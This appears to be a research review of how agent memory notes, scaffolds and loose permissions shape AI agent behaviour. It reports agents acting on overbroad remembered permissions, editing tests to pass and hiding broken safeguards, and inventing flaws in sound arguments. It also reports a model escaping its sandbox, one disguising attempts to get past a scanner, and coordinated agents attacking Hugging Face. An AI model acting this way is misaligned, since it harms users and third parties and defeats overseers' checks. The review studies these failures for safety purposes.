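Liang and colleagues tested this with five Claude models and, in an appendix, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first experiment, a user asked the agent to do one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task. A model judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later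 tasks at 9.

In 200 of the later tasks, inspecting the environment revealed a reason to ask the user before acting. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted without asking, averaged over everyday and coding tasks.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
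| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

After deleting some benchmark results, a Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a note that the user did not want to confirm actions. With that note, the agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten trials. Without it, the agent asked about the account every time. The system prompt in both conditions instructed the agent to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted, so the agent followed the old note over a current instruction.

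Another 100 tasks offered an optional check that would have revealed the problem without interrupting anyone. Notes about not asking suppressed those checks too. Across both sets of tasks, notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7.

Judges rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. Unsafe actions followed the narrower notes 79% of the time and the broadest notes 86% of the time, so narrower wording gave little protection. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still increased unsafe actions in every comparison. A developer who checks an agent's notes for sweeping rules will therefore miss many of the notes that lead to unsafe actions.

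Every test task was designed to fall outside the note's scope, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary use. If one task in twenty fell outside it, Sonnet 4.6, at its 80% rate, would take an unsafe action in about 4 of every 100 tasks, and Fable 5, at 5%, in about 1 of every 400. The decline from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5 is what we would expect if more capable agents compensate for flaws in the systems they operate within, though Anthropic may also have trained its later models more heavily to ask before taking irreversible actions.

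### Requests for kindness and for rigour

The second experiment concerned judgement. In some sessions, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. In others, the user described a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as a failed exam, and complained about being reassured instead of corrected. Each model wrote ten notes of each kind. The researchers then asked the model, in new sessions, to assess mathematical solutions, arguments and poems that the user claimed to have written.

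Notes about kindness made every model 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the weaker of two. The notes affected reasoning less. Fable 5 missed 24.2% of logical fallacies with such a note and 18.7% without one.

Notes about rigour had a much larger effect. The researchers used 40 arguments that two model judges had agreed were sound. Without memory, no model asserted a flaw in more than 4% of them. With a note, Sonnet 5 did so in 64.5%, Opus 4.7 in 60.5%, Fable 5 in 53.9% and Opus 4.8 in 45.8%. Sonnet 4.6, the oldest of the five, had the lowest rate. In one case, without a note, Opus 4.7 praised a business argument for rejecting a false dichotomy, but with a note it called the same move a straw man. With a note, all five models also gave lower grades to strong olympiad proofs.

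Fable 5 kept a clean-up separate from a payment run but made no similar distinction here. One possible reason is that the new task resembles the original request. Someone who asks for strict feedback on their arguments presumably wants it on the next argument too, so recognising a change of context doesn't help. The agent loses sight of the request's purpose, which was to catch real errors. A payment run also has visible stakes that might prompt a second look, while a short comment on an argument does not.

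### Ten legitimate test repairs

The third experiment began with maintenance tasks in which updating a test was the right repair. A project contained a function copied from an outside library, whose maintainers had intentionally changed the function's behaviour. The local test still checked for the old behaviour, and the agent could not edit the function. After ten such sessions, the agents had typically recorded a procedure in their notes: the code is frozen, so change any test that conflicts with it.

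The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was right and the frozen code contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the problem. The researchers also ran the agents on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written task and an agent can pass only by cheating.

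| Model | Broken safeguards hidden, without and with notes | Change in ImpossibleBench cheating, all runs | ImpossibleBench cheating, finished runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11% → 78% | +4 points | 60% → 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3% → 82% | +16 points | 30% → 49% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12% → 77% | +19 points | 88% → 95% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5% → 41% | +45 points | 60% → 95% |
| Fable 5 | 0% → 5% | +1 point | 22% → 34% |

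On ImpossibleBench, the notes had a larger effect on stronger models among the Sonnet and Opus models. They raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% of runs to 74%. For Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, the rate rose only from 18% to 19%.

Both figures are hard to interpret because Liang and colleagues stopped each run at 300 messages and counted the stopped runs as honest. The rates imply that Opus 4.8 finished about 48% of its runs without notes and 78% with them, so part of its increase came from finishing more often. Fable 5 finished about 82% without notes and 56% with them, and the extra stopped runs hid a 12-point increase among the runs that finished. Finished runs are a selected group, so comparing only those isn't fully reliable either, but "barely affected" probably understates the effect on Fable 5.

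The results also come from only six sets of notes per model, and the reported intervals do not account for how much the results might have changed with a different six. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of the broken safeguards after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Nothing about the task explains this rise and fall, so the content of a few notes probably does. The 74% on ImpossibleBench was also measured after ten sessions and could be similarly unstable.

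The ranking was different for the broken safeguards. Opus 4.8 hid about half as many as the weaker models, and Fable 5 hid very few, although a separate safety filter ended 39% of the sessions in which the model had notes. Excluding those sessions raises Fable 5's rate from 5.3% to 8.7%. Changing one expected value takes little skill, so these cases mainly test whether the agent is willing to do it. Passing an impossible test in a large project also takes skill, which may be why the stronger Opus model could make more use of the same bad habit in those tests.

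The transcripts suggest that agents often noticed the difference between the old and new situations. Opus 4.7 rewrote the permission test while remarking that the code had a real security bug. On one ImpossibleBench task, Opus 4.8 first observed that its notes concerned a different kind of project, and left the test alone. When its honest solution failed, it decided that the task matched the pattern in its notes exactly, and edited the test. In the formula's terms, n was high and a was low, and the agent used the note as a justification once honest work had failed.

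Notes about permission did less harm in stronger models, but among the Sonnet and Opus models, the stronger ones cheated more on ImpossibleBench. Fable 5 largely resisted both kinds of note but still invented flaws in more than half of the sound arguments. This unevenness would make sense if Anthropic had trained its models specifically against reckless actions and test tampering, and had paid less attention to excessive criticism. The experiment did not include Fable 5.2, the newest model in that line.

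### Guarding against misplaced memories

Liang and colleagues propose training models to record who granted a permission and for what occasion, and having the scaffold ask before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. They tested neither proposal, but they did find that adding an unrelated user profile to the memory file did not reliably weaken the effect. A long profile lowered Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from 80% to 53% because the model wrote fewer standing rules, but the rules it did write were as harmful as before.

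A simple warning has worked better on a different test. In *MemTrapBench*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) planted 1,050 valid or deliberately false lessons in long conversations and then asked questions that the lessons did not apply to. In one puzzle, the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. Earlier rounds needed only ordinary arithmetic, but the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1 require a factorial (4! = 24). Gemini 3 Flash found that solution without memory and missed it with memory. Its average score was 85.2% without memory and between 54.7% and 71.2% with the five memory methods tested. A prompt telling the model to look out for such traps raised the score of one method, LightMem, from 70.1% to 85.0%, almost exactly the score without memory. The prompt did not lower LightMem's performance on an ordinary memory benchmark.

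Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a monitor that checks the request and the retrieved material before the agent answers. They first had to show that memory was responsible for the violations, because an agent reading an Enron employee's mailbox committed more of them over time even without memory, as the emails grew more sensitive. They therefore gave the agent a fixed set of harmless requests with memories of different lengths and compared its answers with those it gave without memory. Violations caused by memory tended to increase as the memory grew, with no attacker involved. The monitor caught 97% and 98% of these violations in two tests. Those figures don't count false alarms, so they don't show how much useful memory the monitor would block.

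A developer who finds a bad note needs to know where it came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session produced each memory, and a way to restore an earlier version. The same service lets several agents share a store, so an overbroad note can reach agents that weren't in the original session.

### Keeping the answer and losing the working

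A note can also keep a conclusion without the evidence for it. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) gave models a bill for 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, and a false remark that the pens came to $27. The correct total is $46, but a model that accepts the remark gets $55. Kwon then reduced the conversation to a short note with only the wrong total and started a new session in which the user pointed out that the pens subtotal was wrong. No model can recover $46 from that note, so the best response is to decline to answer.

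With an empty note, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 always declined. With the note that kept the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%, so the bad note was worse than none. Among eight models, the results followed the developer more closely than capability. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 always declined, which would fit with capable models compensating for the flawed note, but the small and cheap GPT-4o mini also always declined. Grok 4.3 did much worse than GPT-4o mini despite being far stronger.

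The interface also affected how often models returned the stale total. When Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do, GPT-5.4 returned the stale total in 72% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 85% and Sonnet 4.6 in all of them. When the note was empty and a number was still required, none of the guesses matched the stale total.

Kwon found a similar dependence on a customer-service benchmark, where the agent had to take one action on the basis of a defective note. When they could transfer the case to a human, four frontier models took the wrong action at most 7% of the time. GPT-4o mini and three open Llama models did so 78% to 96% of the time, and the largest Llama model was the worst. When Kwon removed the transfer option, the rate rose to 47% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 79% for GPT-5.4 and 92% for Grok 4.3. Only Opus 4.8 still mostly refused, taking the wrong action 4% of the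 time. The other three models' good conduct had depended on the system offering a transfer, much as GPT-5's did when ImpossibleBench gave it a way to flag a task and leave.

Keeping the quantities and prices instead of the total solved the arithmetic problem, raising correct answers from none to at least 99% for both Llama and Grok with notes no longer than before. Capability mattered most when a note kept only part of the evidence. As the bill grew and less of it fitted into the note, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Llama rose from zero to 46 points, then fell back to zero because neither model could work out the answer once too much was missing.

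Opus 4.8 also failed in a more polished way. When a note had lost some items, it added up the rest correctly and presented the result as the full total, without a warning, in all 96 cases. Adding a line that recorded how many of the original items remained reduced this to 2 cases. Llama mostly ignored the line and still gave a wrong total without a warning in 62 of 96 cases. The scaffold can also check a note when it is written, without relying on the model that later reads it. It recomputes the answer from the note and rejects the note if the result differs from the answer computed from the full source. Kwon's version of this check caught all 456 incomplete notes. The check works only when a program can recompute the answer from the source, as it can with a bill but not with a user's preference.

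### Records of failure

The shortest-lived memory is the record of the current session. When a tool call fails, most scaffolds add the call and its error message to the text that the model reads next, on the assumption that the model will then avoid it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether it does, using the following quantity:

**G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + failure record)**

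Here π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes the call a in context C. If the record works as intended, the failed call becomes less likely and G is positive. G was negative for all six models Gumaan tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. On average, the record made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

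The likely cause is copying. Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call in the text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Larger models within a family copied less. In the SmolLM2 family, the factor per token was about 3.4 for the 135-million-parameter model, 2.5 for the 360-million model and 2.0 for the 1.7-billion model. This is a kind of compensation, but the larger models did not make better use of the error message. Gumaan did not test frontier models and warns against extrapolating to them.

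The remedies that reduced repetition changed the record. In 24 tasks with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, 31% of failed calls repeated an earlier failure exactly. Blocking the exact text of earlier failures cut that to 8%, and replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong cut it to 16%, though the sample was too small to be sure of the second reduction. Neither helped the model complete more tasks. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition. Deleting the failed attempt raised repetition to 80%, because the model always generated its most likely next token and, with the attempt gone, its input was exactly the text that had produced the mistake.

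## Whether stronger models depend less on scaffold design

A scaffold can lower an agent's results even when every instruction, test and note in it is correct, because its designers may have made poor decisions about how the agent plans, which tools it has, how much of its earlier work it sees or when it stops. Many developers expect these decisions to matter less as models improve, because a strong model can plan for itself and work around an awkward tool.

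### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace tested this expectation on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The study used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, with three attempts at each. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Five models worked under three scaffolds:

- ReAct is the standard loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
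- Planner-Actor-Rater has three roles. A planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or asks for more work.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without any tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

Starace predicted that the three flagship models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would have smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds than the less capable models. The table gives those gaps in percentage points, with and without the runs that a software defect ended.

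| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, defect excluded | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, defect excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The prediction fit the results at Level 1, where Haiku's gap between scaffolds was 23 points and the flagships' gaps were 4 to 13. It failed at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap in the study with the defective runs excluded, scoring 84% under Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% under ReAct. Part of the contrast between levels may be a ceiling effect. Without the defect, the flagships scored between 79% and 85% at Level 1 under every scaffold, so a better design could add little.

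The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that a software defect cut short. Anthropic's interface returned an error code that its published software could not read, which ended 314 runs, all by Claude models under the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces Opus's gap to 14 points. Excluding them assumes that they would have gone as well as the rest. They probably would not have, because the error tended to appear after the scaffold had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long record, and agents tend to produce long records on hard questions. The true gap is likely to be somewhere between the two figures.

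The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct came with a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Opus's gap at Level 2 is between ReAct and a planning scaffold, so it reflects the tools as well as the design. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and the difference between them is therefore the clean comparison, as Starace points out. These are the differences in points, with the defective runs excluded:

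| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

The rejected prediction looks much better on this comparison. Haiku did far worse when it had to plan everything in advance, while Sonnet's and Opus's performance hardly changed. Gemini is an exception at Level 2, where it did better with the advance plan. Haiku probably struggled because it had to commit to a plan before seeing any web pages or files, and the scaffold's instructions then required it to follow that plan. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a bad plan hurt larger models more, but the researchers supplied the plan. Here each model wrote its own, and a stronger model presumably writes a better one.

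All five models also ran with reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to agents that do some of their own planning by reasoning before they act.

### Help and harm

Even a clean gap in scores between two scaffolds does not show amplification. Suppose a strong model scores 60 under an ordinary scaffold. A bad scaffold might lower that to 40 while a good one leaves it at 60, or the bad one might leave it at 60 while a good one raises it to 80. The gap is 20 points either way, but a flaw lowers the model's score only in the first case. In the second, the model needs a good scaffold to do its best, and the bad one just fails to help.

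At Level 2, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and its browser and 84% with the planning scaffolds. The 28-point gap could mean that the planning scaffolds helped Opus or that ReAct and its browser held it back, and the experiment doesn't establish which score is the right baseline. Haiku, the weakest model, scored 46% at Level 1 under two of the scaffolds and 23% under the third, which looks more clearly like harm.

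*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also tests each model without a scaffold, with the whole text in its prompt, as a baseline. Its four tasks involve searching long collections of material, for example to find the five pairs of equivalent programs among 200. The table gives average accuracy over the four tasks.

| Model | No scaffold | Best scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
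| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 68.0% | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% | 25.0% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 38.5% | 38.5 |

As commonly expected, the weaker models gained more from a good scaffold. But a scaffold could also badly hurt the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, its accuracy fell from 44% to 0% on the program pairs and from 44% to 10% on a task of finding 15 contradictory memos among 700. With mini-swe-agent, a simpler scaffold, its accuracy on the memo task rose to 100%, so the model was capable of doing it.

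Averaged over all four tasks, the OpenCode scaffold lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 19.5 points, from 60% to 40.5%, and raised Qwen's from 0% to 38.5%. This is amplification by the definition used here, but in a rather trivial sense, because Qwen's accuracy could not have fallen below 0%. A better test would use a weaker model that could already do a fair share of the tasks unaided.

### Prompts with more structure

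*It's Not the Capability* varied only the scaffold's prompt. Six models did 24 small tasks in an artificial twelve-file project, such as fixing a bug or reporting a setting in a fixed data format. The light prompt gave the model a role and the task. The balanced prompt added a four-step procedure and a list of files the model could change. The strict prompt set out six stages, from a preliminary check to a final report, and included success criteria and instructions for verifying the work.

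| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4, 2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |

Gemini did worse with more elaborate prompts, completing 23 of the 24 jobs with the light prompt, 14 with the balanced one and 16 with the strict one. All 18 failures under the two longer prompts were answers in the wrong format, and Gemini still edited and repaired files without error. The paper suggests that instructions to work in stages led the model to explain its work in prose when the job called for only data. An automatic check labelled these failures, and some of the answers that couldn't be parsed might also have been wrong. But Gemini had solved nearly all of the same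 jobs with the light prompt, so a scaffold that extracted the data from the surrounding prose would probably have recovered most of the loss.

The evidence that strict prompts help a reasoning model is weaker. Qwen3.5-122B completed 22 jobs with the strict prompt, 18 with the balanced one, and 21 with the light one, with only one run per prompt. It was faster with the strict prompt, averaging 23 seconds per job compared with 35 with the light one, perhaps because explicit criteria reduced the amount of reasoning needed.

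Model size does not predict how a prompt's structure affects performance. One model with 2 billion parameters performed about the same regardless of the prompt, while another went from no successes to 14 and then down to one as the structure increased. The light prompt was a poor design for that second model because it gave too little guidance, whereas for Gemini the guidance was the problem. A developer therefore can't always tell whether a scaffold feature is a flaw without knowing which model will use it.

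The most capable model also did worse than the others in a small test on business documents. Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* describes a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which agents resolved errors in 44 supplier invoices. The premium configuration resolved 91% without human help, a budget one 95% and a mid-tier one all 44. Every failure occurred in detecting duplicate invoices, which required weighing five competing rules. The premium model hedged on borderline matches. The premium and mid-tier configurations differed on only four invoices, and if they were equally good, all four would still favour the same one by chance about one time in eight. Referring a doubtful invoice to a person also counts against a model on this measure, though it may be the right thing to do.

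### Splitting a question

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied a scaffold that accidentally withholds information from the model. Six models from early 2026 answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both without a scaffold and under three different ones, producing 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed).

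On average, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time without a scaffold, 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. Under the third scaffold, map-reduce, the rate fell to 68.6%. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original task, and a final call combines their answers.

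In an invented example, a passage describes a grandfather and his grandson outside a phone shop, and the question is which of them finds phones difficult. The passage doesn't say, so the correct option is "cannot be determined". But the model splits off a sub-question about whether older or younger people usually have more trouble with phones. A worker replies that older people do, which is a reasonable answer to that sub-question. In the final call, that reply looks like a reason to choose the grandfather.

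Gringras found answer options in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The final call received the full question with its options, so it could in principle have discarded the workers' answers and started again. Instead, about 92% of the errors under map-reduce were confident wrong answers. With DeepSeek V3.2, biased answers on the social bias benchmark rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

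To find out how much the missing answer options mattered, Gringras restored them for every worker on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama 4 recovered nothing, although it had lost less to begin with. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery. Gringras does not regard these losses as a straightforward decline in the models' underlying safety, because many of them come from breaking up a multiple-choice question.

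In another experiment, the scaffold had a different flaw. It made the same number of calls but told the model, with increasing insistence, to review its answer for bias. At the most insistent setting, models tended to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer. The table compares the effect of this review on accuracy, over 300 questions about bias, with the effect of map-reduce on safe answers across the benchmarks.

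| Model | Change under map-reduce, in points | Change under insistent bias review, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | −13.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | −22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | −4.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | −4.3 |

Opus lost the most of any model to map-reduce and the least to the bias review. One plausible explanation is that the review left the passage in view, so a model that understood it could stand by its answer, whereas a map-reduce worker could not consider options it had never seen. Better judgement helps more with a misleading instruction than with missing information. This is not a general rule about capable models, however. Map-reduce slightly raised the rate of safe answers for Gemini 3 Pro, which was also among the leading models of the time, although Gemini's results exclude the sycophancy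 questions.

The averages also hide effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's rate of independent answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Splitting a question may separate it from the user's stated opinion, which could help a model that usually gives in to such opinions, but Gringras did not test that explanation. The scaffold with a critic changed the overall average by less than a point, but it reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer.

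Opus 4.6 was also the main model that Gringras used to build the test software, which might have favoured it in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

### Scaffolds made for weaker models

If weaker models depend more on their scaffolds, a scaffold designed for their weaknesses should help them a great deal. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven routine business tasks, such as auditing attendance records and approving equipment budgets. A frontier model rewrote a generic scaffold for each task and each of three small models, using records of the small model's failures.

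| Model | Generic scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | not tested |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 26.9% | 74.8% |
| Ministral 3, 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% |

Adapting the scaffold significantly improved results in 16 of the 21 task-model pairs. On budget approvals, Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's 97.3%. The adapted scaffold gave Gemma a step-by-step procedure and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message twice.

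These gains are evidence that the small models depended on scaffold design. The generic scaffold left them to do things they could not do reliably, but it did not mislead them. Gemini did well enough with the generic scaffold that it had only about 10 points left to gain, so an adapted scaffold could not have helped it as much as one helped Gemma. Yang and colleagues never gave Gemini an adapted scaffold, so their experiment does not show how much it would have gained.

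Among the three small models, though, the weakest, Ministral, gained the least, at 15.5 points compared with 48.8 for Gemma. It scored zero on two of the tasks both before and after adaptation. A scaffold can supply the steps, but the model must still be able to carry them out. A good scaffold may therefore help most when a model is moderately capable at a given task, which would help explain why studies of different models and tasks find opposite trends.

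*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of difference between tasks when it compared mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, with the more elaborate OpenCode across ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. When the task was to repair a reported bug, the elaborate scaffold mainly helped the weaker models. On more open-ended work, such as building a whole program, only the more capable models could make good use of it. Starace's results are similar, with the stronger Claude models gaining little from planning scaffolds at Level 1 and a good deal at Level 2. Hu and colleagues call elaborate scaffolds "capability amplifiers" for open-ended work, but this refers to stronger models gaining more from a useful design, not to a flawed design doing them more damage.

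A weak model can also turn a reasonable design into a flaw. Many scaffolds end a run when the model declares it has finished. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) points out that this rule suits models that are usually right about being finished. In its tests of models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, the typical failure was a normal exit that left the working directory empty. Checking that the required files exist would catch this failure, but a model that reliably finishes its work would hardly need the check.

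### Scaffolds a model knows

How well a model does under a scaffold may also depend on whether it encountered that scaffold in training. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a set of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.3% of the time under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 69.8% of the time under OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% under all four scaffolds tested, well below Opus under Claude Code but well above it under Codex.

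The stronger model's larger gap could reflect how it was trained, rather than a greater sensitivity to scaffolds among stronger models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest that developers may train models inside their own scaffolds and adjust each to suit the other. Opus's loss under Codex could then come from unfamiliarity, and a model of any strength with the same training might show it. The researchers' analysis of 18 models on a public leaderboard cannot confirm this explanation, but it shows that the same change of scaffold improved some models on GAIA and made others worse.

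Changing the scaffold does not always help. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* ran four models on 58 of its chains of coding requests under three alternative scaffolds. None of the scaffolds improved any model's pass rate, presumably because they do not help agents notice the mistakes they have missed and are building on.

The largest recent effect of scaffold design on a frontier model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard scaffold and 99.9% under one designed for OpenAI's interface. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the other preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the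 ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes had also tripled the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A scaffold that discards reasoning should hurt a stronger model more, because the stronger model has more useful work to lose. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of each game and wrote them down in a compact notation of its own. If the scaffold discards that reasoning, the model has to repeat the work or continue without it. A model that never worked out the rules would lose much less. This should hold even if the stronger model is better at taking notes. However, neither organisation reports results for a weak model under both scaffolds, so the comparison that would confirm this is missing.

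## Persistent agents and loose permissions

A scaffold also sets what an agent can access, such as files, networks and accounts. These permissions are often looser than the task requires. The sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agent, may also have unknown gaps, which do no damage until an agent reaches them.

Suppose each attempt to get round an obstacle has an independent 0.5% chance of revealing a gap. An agent that gives up after 5 attempts will find one about 2.5% of the time, and an agent that makes 500 will find one about 92% of the time. This is true even if the second agent is no cleverer at each attempt. Both agents would look equally safe in a test that stopped them after five attempts.

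An agent that reaches a gap still has to recognise that the gap is useful, and the damage then depends on how much the agent can do once through it. In the formula for exploited flaws, n covers both reaching and recognising a gap, and t includes what the agent achieves afterwards. Persistence mainly helps an agent reach gaps, while skill can help with all three steps.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested agents on shared infrastructure that let them do more than anyone had delegated to them. Recognizing the forbidden action as an option mattered more than having permission to take it, since no agent overstepped its assignment unless that action was among its listed options. When it was listed, a competitive objective led agents to overstep, and stating the payoff made them do so more. Some newer models declined, though not reliably, and for reasons other than the limits of their assignment.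 Loose permissions may therefore be harmless when an agent picks from a list that leaves out forbidden actions, but an agent that can work out its own options could find those actions without the list.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a few staff members' use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the sandbox's limits, but this one often kept trying.

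In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for a public submission on the code-hosting site GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries.

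The system had two flaws: conflicting instructions and a gap in the sandbox. Earlier models gave up on the public submission, which suggests that they had also chosen the wrong instruction but the sandbox had made that choice harmless. If so, the new model was no more willing to disobey than they were, but it was better able to get past the sandbox. This is the clearest example of persistence activating a dormant flaw, but it is a single anecdote, and OpenAI doesn't report how many times it ran the earlier models.

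In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to its problem. When an automated scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and stated, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was getting round the scanner. Each step could pass a check that examined one action at a time.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had captured none of this. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews each full run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the agent could kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

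Part of the fix was to make the model more capable. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training one to remember them better kept it aligned for longer. A model that can work for days but loses track of its instructions is dangerous partly because its abilities are uneven, and improving the weaker ability is one way to compensate.

### The Hugging Face incident

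The most serious case began in July 2026 with ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, and left its usual safeguards off to measure their full ability. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

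According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the platform's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. On July 19, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

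Faulty tasks triggered this. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified vulnerability cannot be exploited in 30% to 40% of the target programs, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. If an agent had given up on an impossible task, OpenAI would have lost only one run.

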